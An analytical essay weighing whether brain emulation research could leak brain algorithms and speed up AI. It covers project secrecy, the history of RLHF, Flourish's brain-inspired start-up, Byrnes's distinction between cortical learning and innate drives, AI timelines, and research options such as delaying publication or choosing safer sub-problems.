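One way to avoid speeding up AI would be to do all the work inside a single secret project and release nothing until the emulation runs. Some people take the idea of a crash programme seriously. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue about one such proposal, whose participants include Anders Sandberg, co-author of a well-known 2008 roadmap for emulation. The essay argues that a human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people had ever made, and that nobody could keep such a long and difficult project secret.

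A project this large could plausibly leak. A staff of 500 working for 20 years amounts to 10,000 person-years. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63. The Manhattan Project was much shorter and leaked anyway. But a leak may not reveal everything. The Soviet project needed years of work even after it received detailed papers from Los Alamos, so keeping most of the work secret might still slow imitators down.

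The other way to avoid speeding up AI is to copy a brain without understanding it. A team would scan a brain in extreme detail, run the scan as a program and avoid learning how any of it worked. If the program failed, the team would disband and publish nothing. The author replies that proposals to make emulation affordable nearly always depend on simplifying something, which takes some understanding. The author adds that a team that did manage a blind copy would have built the equipment to copy a small piece of cortex along the way.

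A long comment beneath the essay, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, gives another reason to doubt that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding it. The commenter says that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed by simulating every transistor in a chip, but that an engineer who understands the game's logic can run it on almost anything. If brains are similar, nobody will run a useful emulation before learning a good deal about the brain's algorithms, which is the danger described in the essay.

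Some emulation researchers would use machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. The author objects that this makes the result more capable without making it much more human. It is easy to reward a model for doing a task well but much harder to reward it for doing the task as a particular person's brain would. The result might behave like that person for 30 seconds and then drift as its non-human learning rules take effect.

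A cautious team could instead reproduce only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes that allow learning. The author accepts that this would withhold the most dangerous part, but thinks a person who cannot form new memories or concepts would be about as useful as the language models that already exist.

The earlier calculation may undervalue partial success. Commenters discussed creating something like a research institute from many copies of a person, each running for a limited time before it became inaccurate. The author doubted that copies lasting two minutes would achieve much, but thought five or ten hours began to seem plausible and a month would probably be enough. If those guesses are right, an emulation could start doing good before it could stay accurate indefinitely, which makes the odds slightly less bleak. But the author suspected that six months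 of accuracy would be about as hard to achieve as permanent accuracy.

### A precedent from AI safety research

The essay bases part of its forecast on the history of AI safety. In the author's account, safety researchers who worked openly on the mechanisms of advanced AI helped to speed it up, and neither they nor those who avoided the mechanisms learned how to make it safe. The author now thinks it was probably a mistake to publish even a theoretical paper, co-written years earlier, about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

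Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of this account. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, with safety as a main motive. They used about 900 comparisons to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which came out that November.

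Safety researchers published a technique, and companies used it to make AI more useful and popular, which fits the essay well. It is less clear how much the technique sped up AI. Christiano argued in 2023 that the effect was small, because training on examples of good answers works nearly as well and ChatGPT would have had a similar impact without human feedback. He had a stake in that conclusion, but supervised training on such examples was certainly available.

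The history of human feedback supports the premise that AI companies exploit useful safety research, but it is little evidence about whether a partial brain emulation would be useful to them. Human feedback solved a problem the companies already had, in models they had already built, and their engineers could try it within weeks. A simulated piece of cortex would be an unfamiliar component that no existing AI system needs.

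### Has anything flowed from brains to AI?

The author's impression is that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to have much worth borrowing. This could be true, but then we can't infer anything about future transfers from the lack of past ones, so that lack can't count as evidence against the argument.

The concession is also a little too generous. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) describes two fields that began together and then grew apart. Artificial neural networks began as a crude model of real neurons. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles, and other cells that seem to combine their signals. This inspired the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima to design a layered image-recognition network in 1980,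 an ancestor of the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s. Fukushima needed only the general arrangement of the cells, not a scan or an emulation. The transfer also took decades, which is little evidence that the industry quickly takes up every finding about the brain.

AI now helps brain emulation research considerably. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the progress in mapping brains and simulating their circuits. If they are right, the companies best able to extract algorithms from brain data may be able to do so with public data and their own models, whatever emulation researchers decide.

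Some emulation researchers want the transfer to happen. Schons compares emulations to the instruments that let chemists borrow from nature, and hopes to study the brain's solutions to computational problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". The essay's author considers this transfer the harm to be avoided.

According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the American start-up Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 to try something similar, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The company wants to build brain-inspired models that need much less power than language models.

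InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026) gives more detail, but it relies on another Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Wired article. Thomas Reardon, who helped create Microsoft's first web browser, founded Flourish and has hired more than 20 specialists. They are buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that recur throughout the cortex. Flourish aims to build a full artificial counterpart of the brain in seven to ten years. An earlier product would imitate the hippocampus, which helps form memories, so that a model could keep learning while people used it.

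The essay quotes a neuroscientist at Flourish who wants to collect data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. It also names Astera Neuro, which has a similar plan and funding. These groups are good evidence that somebody would use a leaked brain algorithm, but much weaker evidence that one exists in a form that would improve AI. Investors can be wrong, as the funders of the Human Brain Project were.

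Flourish also weakens the argument, because an emulation project that leaks the brain's algorithms does less additional harm if Flourish would find them anyway. The author partly accepts this, saying that a race to complete an emulation might be worth trying if Flourish or another group had found the algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI.

### Mapping motives instead of learning

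Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, while older structures deep in the brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply innate drives like hunger, loneliness and compassion. Understanding the learning algorithm could allow someone to build a more capable AI, whereas understanding the drives might help them give an AI decent motives. Byrnes therefore hopes that scientists will work out the cortex later rather than sooner, but is enthusiastic about brain wiring diagrams.

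A wiring diagram should help more with understanding drives than with understanding learning. According to a comment apparently written by Byrnes, neuroscientists have studied the cortex in tens of thousands of papers, and thousands of small studies have examined its repeating circuits. A map of the whole brain would add little about those circuits. It would also be a snapshot, so it might in principle show what an animal knows but not how it learns something new. The drives, by contrast, involve a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and specialists characterise about ten of them a year. If there are 3,000 groups, this will take 300 years. A map could show specialists which groups to study first.

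A serious objection to this argument is that, although research leaks, what leaks may not help AI developers much. A copy of a piece of cortex captures its wiring at one moment. Without the rules by which that piece changes, the copy cannot learn, and it may add little to existing AI models, which already hold a great deal of fixed knowledge.

The essay's author replied that a published map would still make a partial emulation significantly easier. Someone could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it by ordinary machine learning, without understanding how it works. Nobody has tried this, and the published models of fly circuits don't settle whether it would work, since a fly has no cortex. But the author also said that the essay's arguments are not mainly about projects that only map wiring, and deferred to Byrnes on some of the science. Byrnes, if the comment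 is his, agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would probably do harm. They still disagree about which parts of the work are dangerous.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case to American policymakers. They complain that existing maps of mammalian brains omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They regard training on human feedback as a workaround that corrects a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged.

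The author doubts that research on drives will solve alignment. It may be safe to publish because it avoids the central questions about how intelligence works, but for the same reason the author expects it to miss how a mind's goals hold up when that mind learns and revises itself. The comment apparently by Byrnes compares the problem with raising children, whose decisions nobody can foresee but whose dispositions parents can influence. The author answers that children start out human, unlike an AI designed from scratch. If the author is right, maps of the drives are less valuable than their supporters hope, though that would not make them dangerous.

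### Would it be good to have emulations first?

The essay grants that a true emulation would be worth its risks, but not everyone agrees. *Whole brain emulation* (Hilton, 2022), a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists arguments on both sides, mostly adapted from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People know a lot about human minds, so they might understand an emulation better than another kind of AI. Researchers would probably emulate a worm long before a person, which would give society some warning. On the other hand, humans can be selfish and cruel, and an emulated person's motives might change in a digital world. One commenter on the essay adds that emulations who enhanced themselves could become far more powerful than everyone else, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

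The 80,000 Hours profile includes a version of the essay's worry. Emulation might need good scanners and computers more than a theory of the brain, but the data could still help people build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a particular one. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds. Humanity might also have to survive two dangerous changes, first the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of a more capable kind of AI. The profile concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation will come first.

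Eckersley and Sandberg (2013), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, looked mainly at the risks of emulations themselves. They thought emulations would probably be safer if they arrived early, because slower computers would make the effects more gradual. They suggested less confidently that scanning brains before fully understanding them might help, because many emulations could then exist from the start instead of a few. The essay's reply to blind copying counts against that suggestion, because a team may need to understand brains first.

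People have long worried about whether brain emulation or brain-inspired AI would come first. Participants in a workshop connected with the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, reportedly put an 85 per cent chance on brain-inspired AI arriving first. Byrnes cites the report from that event as an example of how people concerned about AI risk have seen emulation as desirable but unrealistic. The figure is the opinion of a small group before deep learning came to dominate AI. It is also a forecast about which technology comes first, and does not show that work on one would lead to the other.

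### If AI arrives before the leak

As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems owe very little to recent neuroscience and are improving fast. Emulation is much further away. Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed human brain emulations modest and says they may not be feasible for decades. Schons suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, provided that a smaller brain is emulated successfully first. The margins of error are ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

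A leaked result can speed up AI only by the time developers would otherwise have needed:

speed-up = max(year developers would get the ability anyway − year of the leak, 0).

Suppose a useful partial emulation leaks in 2036, and that without it AI developers have a 0.7 chance of reaching the same ability by 2030, a 0.2 chance of reaching it in 2040 and a 0.1 chance of reaching it in 2050. The leak speeds up AI only in the 30 per cent of cases in which AI progress is slow, so the expected speed-up is 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 2.2 years.

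This explains part of the disagreement, because the author thinks advanced general AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and hopes that treaties and social pressure will delay it. During a long pause, small groups of theorists would be hard to police, and discoveries about the brain could undermine the pause. The commenter, apparently Byrnes, thinks the chance that advanced general AI is over 20 years away is below one half, though not far below, and considers a worldwide halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely.

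Fast AI progress reduces both the harm from emulation research and its benefit. If the full emulation in the example arrives in 2048 and nothing leaks, it comes before the AI in one case out of ten. If the partial emulation leaks in 2036, the full emulation comes first in none of the cases. The objection that leaks will arrive too late is therefore a good reason to worry less about emulation research, but not to expect it to reduce the risk from AI.

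A commenter raised a different objection, that AI companies have no trouble making progress without neuroscience. The author replied that people want a human emulation because it could do something decisive that existing AI can't. If it could, the project would at some point have to put that ability into a computer, where other developers could take it. If AI can already do everything a person can, an emulation is less useful.

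The dilemma counts against valuing emulations for their abilities, but less against valuing them because they could be trusted. An emulation no cleverer than the AI of its day might still be useful for checking that AI's work, and its leaked parts would add little to what AI developers already had. The author would answer that a trustworthy emulation is harder to make than a merely capable one. That seems right, but capable, untrustworthy emulations do little extra harm if AI systems are already as capable.

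### What emulation researchers could do

Researchers who take the argument seriously have several options. The table shows which premise each one addresses.

| Option | Premise it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | That AI developers would gain much from partial results (publishers bet that they won't) | Nobody can withdraw a published method |
| Delay publication | That methods and confidence spread | Staff can still change jobs, and others may find the same thing |
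| Seal the project | That methods and confidence spread | The project is too large and long to stay sealed, and has few outside critics |
| Choose safer sub-problems | That the work must pass through results useful to AI developers | Funders may be unable to tell which sub-problems are safe |

The essay's curve leaves out some benefits of publishing. Partial results can help medicine and basic neuroscience long before anyone emulates a person. *Digital people could make AI safer* mentions brain–computer interfaces as a possible early benefit. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open methods and free software, provided the computers running emulations could be kept secure. If attackers could easily steal computing time or copies of emulations, openness might be more dangerous. Keeping those computers secure looks harder now that AI systems can take over simulated company networks,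 although the same systems can find flaws for defenders to repair.

Delay is most useful for a result that others would not soon find. Withholding a better way to measure how synapses change might gain years, but withholding another map of cortical wiring would gain little if Byrnes is right about what is already known. Researchers can also postpone the work itself. One commenter is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive people whose brains have been preserved, and expects most of that work to come after the main transition to advanced AI, if humanity survives it. Emulation can wait for that purpose, as long as brains are preserved now.

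Secrecy makes more sense for a component than for the whole project. A small team could plausibly keep one learning rule secret for a few years, but hundreds of people could hardly hide a complete emulation programme for decades. The small team would also have to hide that its rule worked. The release of o1 seems to have spurred rivals partly by showing how far a neglected approach could go. Announcing that a simulated piece of cortex learns as well as a real one could spur rivals in the same way, even if the team didn't disclose the rule.

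Choosing safer sub-problems is the most promising option, because it doesn't depend on keeping anyone quiet. A usable test from the long comment is whether a finding is necessary only for making AI safe, in which case nobody else may bother to look for it. If the finding is necessary for building advanced AI at all, somebody will make it before such AI exists, so publishing it early for the sake of safety gains little. By this test, the circuits behind compassion are a better subject than how neurons in the cortex learn.

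The essay's author worries that funders can't apply such tests reliably, since they have, in the author's view, already funded safety work that did more harm than good. The author compares them to a buyer in a used-car lot who knows that it probably has a good car but can't tell which one, and so should shop elsewhere. The author would prefer to fund research on raising human intelligence by biological means. The comment apparently by Byrnes objects that people with enhanced intelligence would get better at building AI as well as at making it safe, so this alternative also has a dual-use problem.
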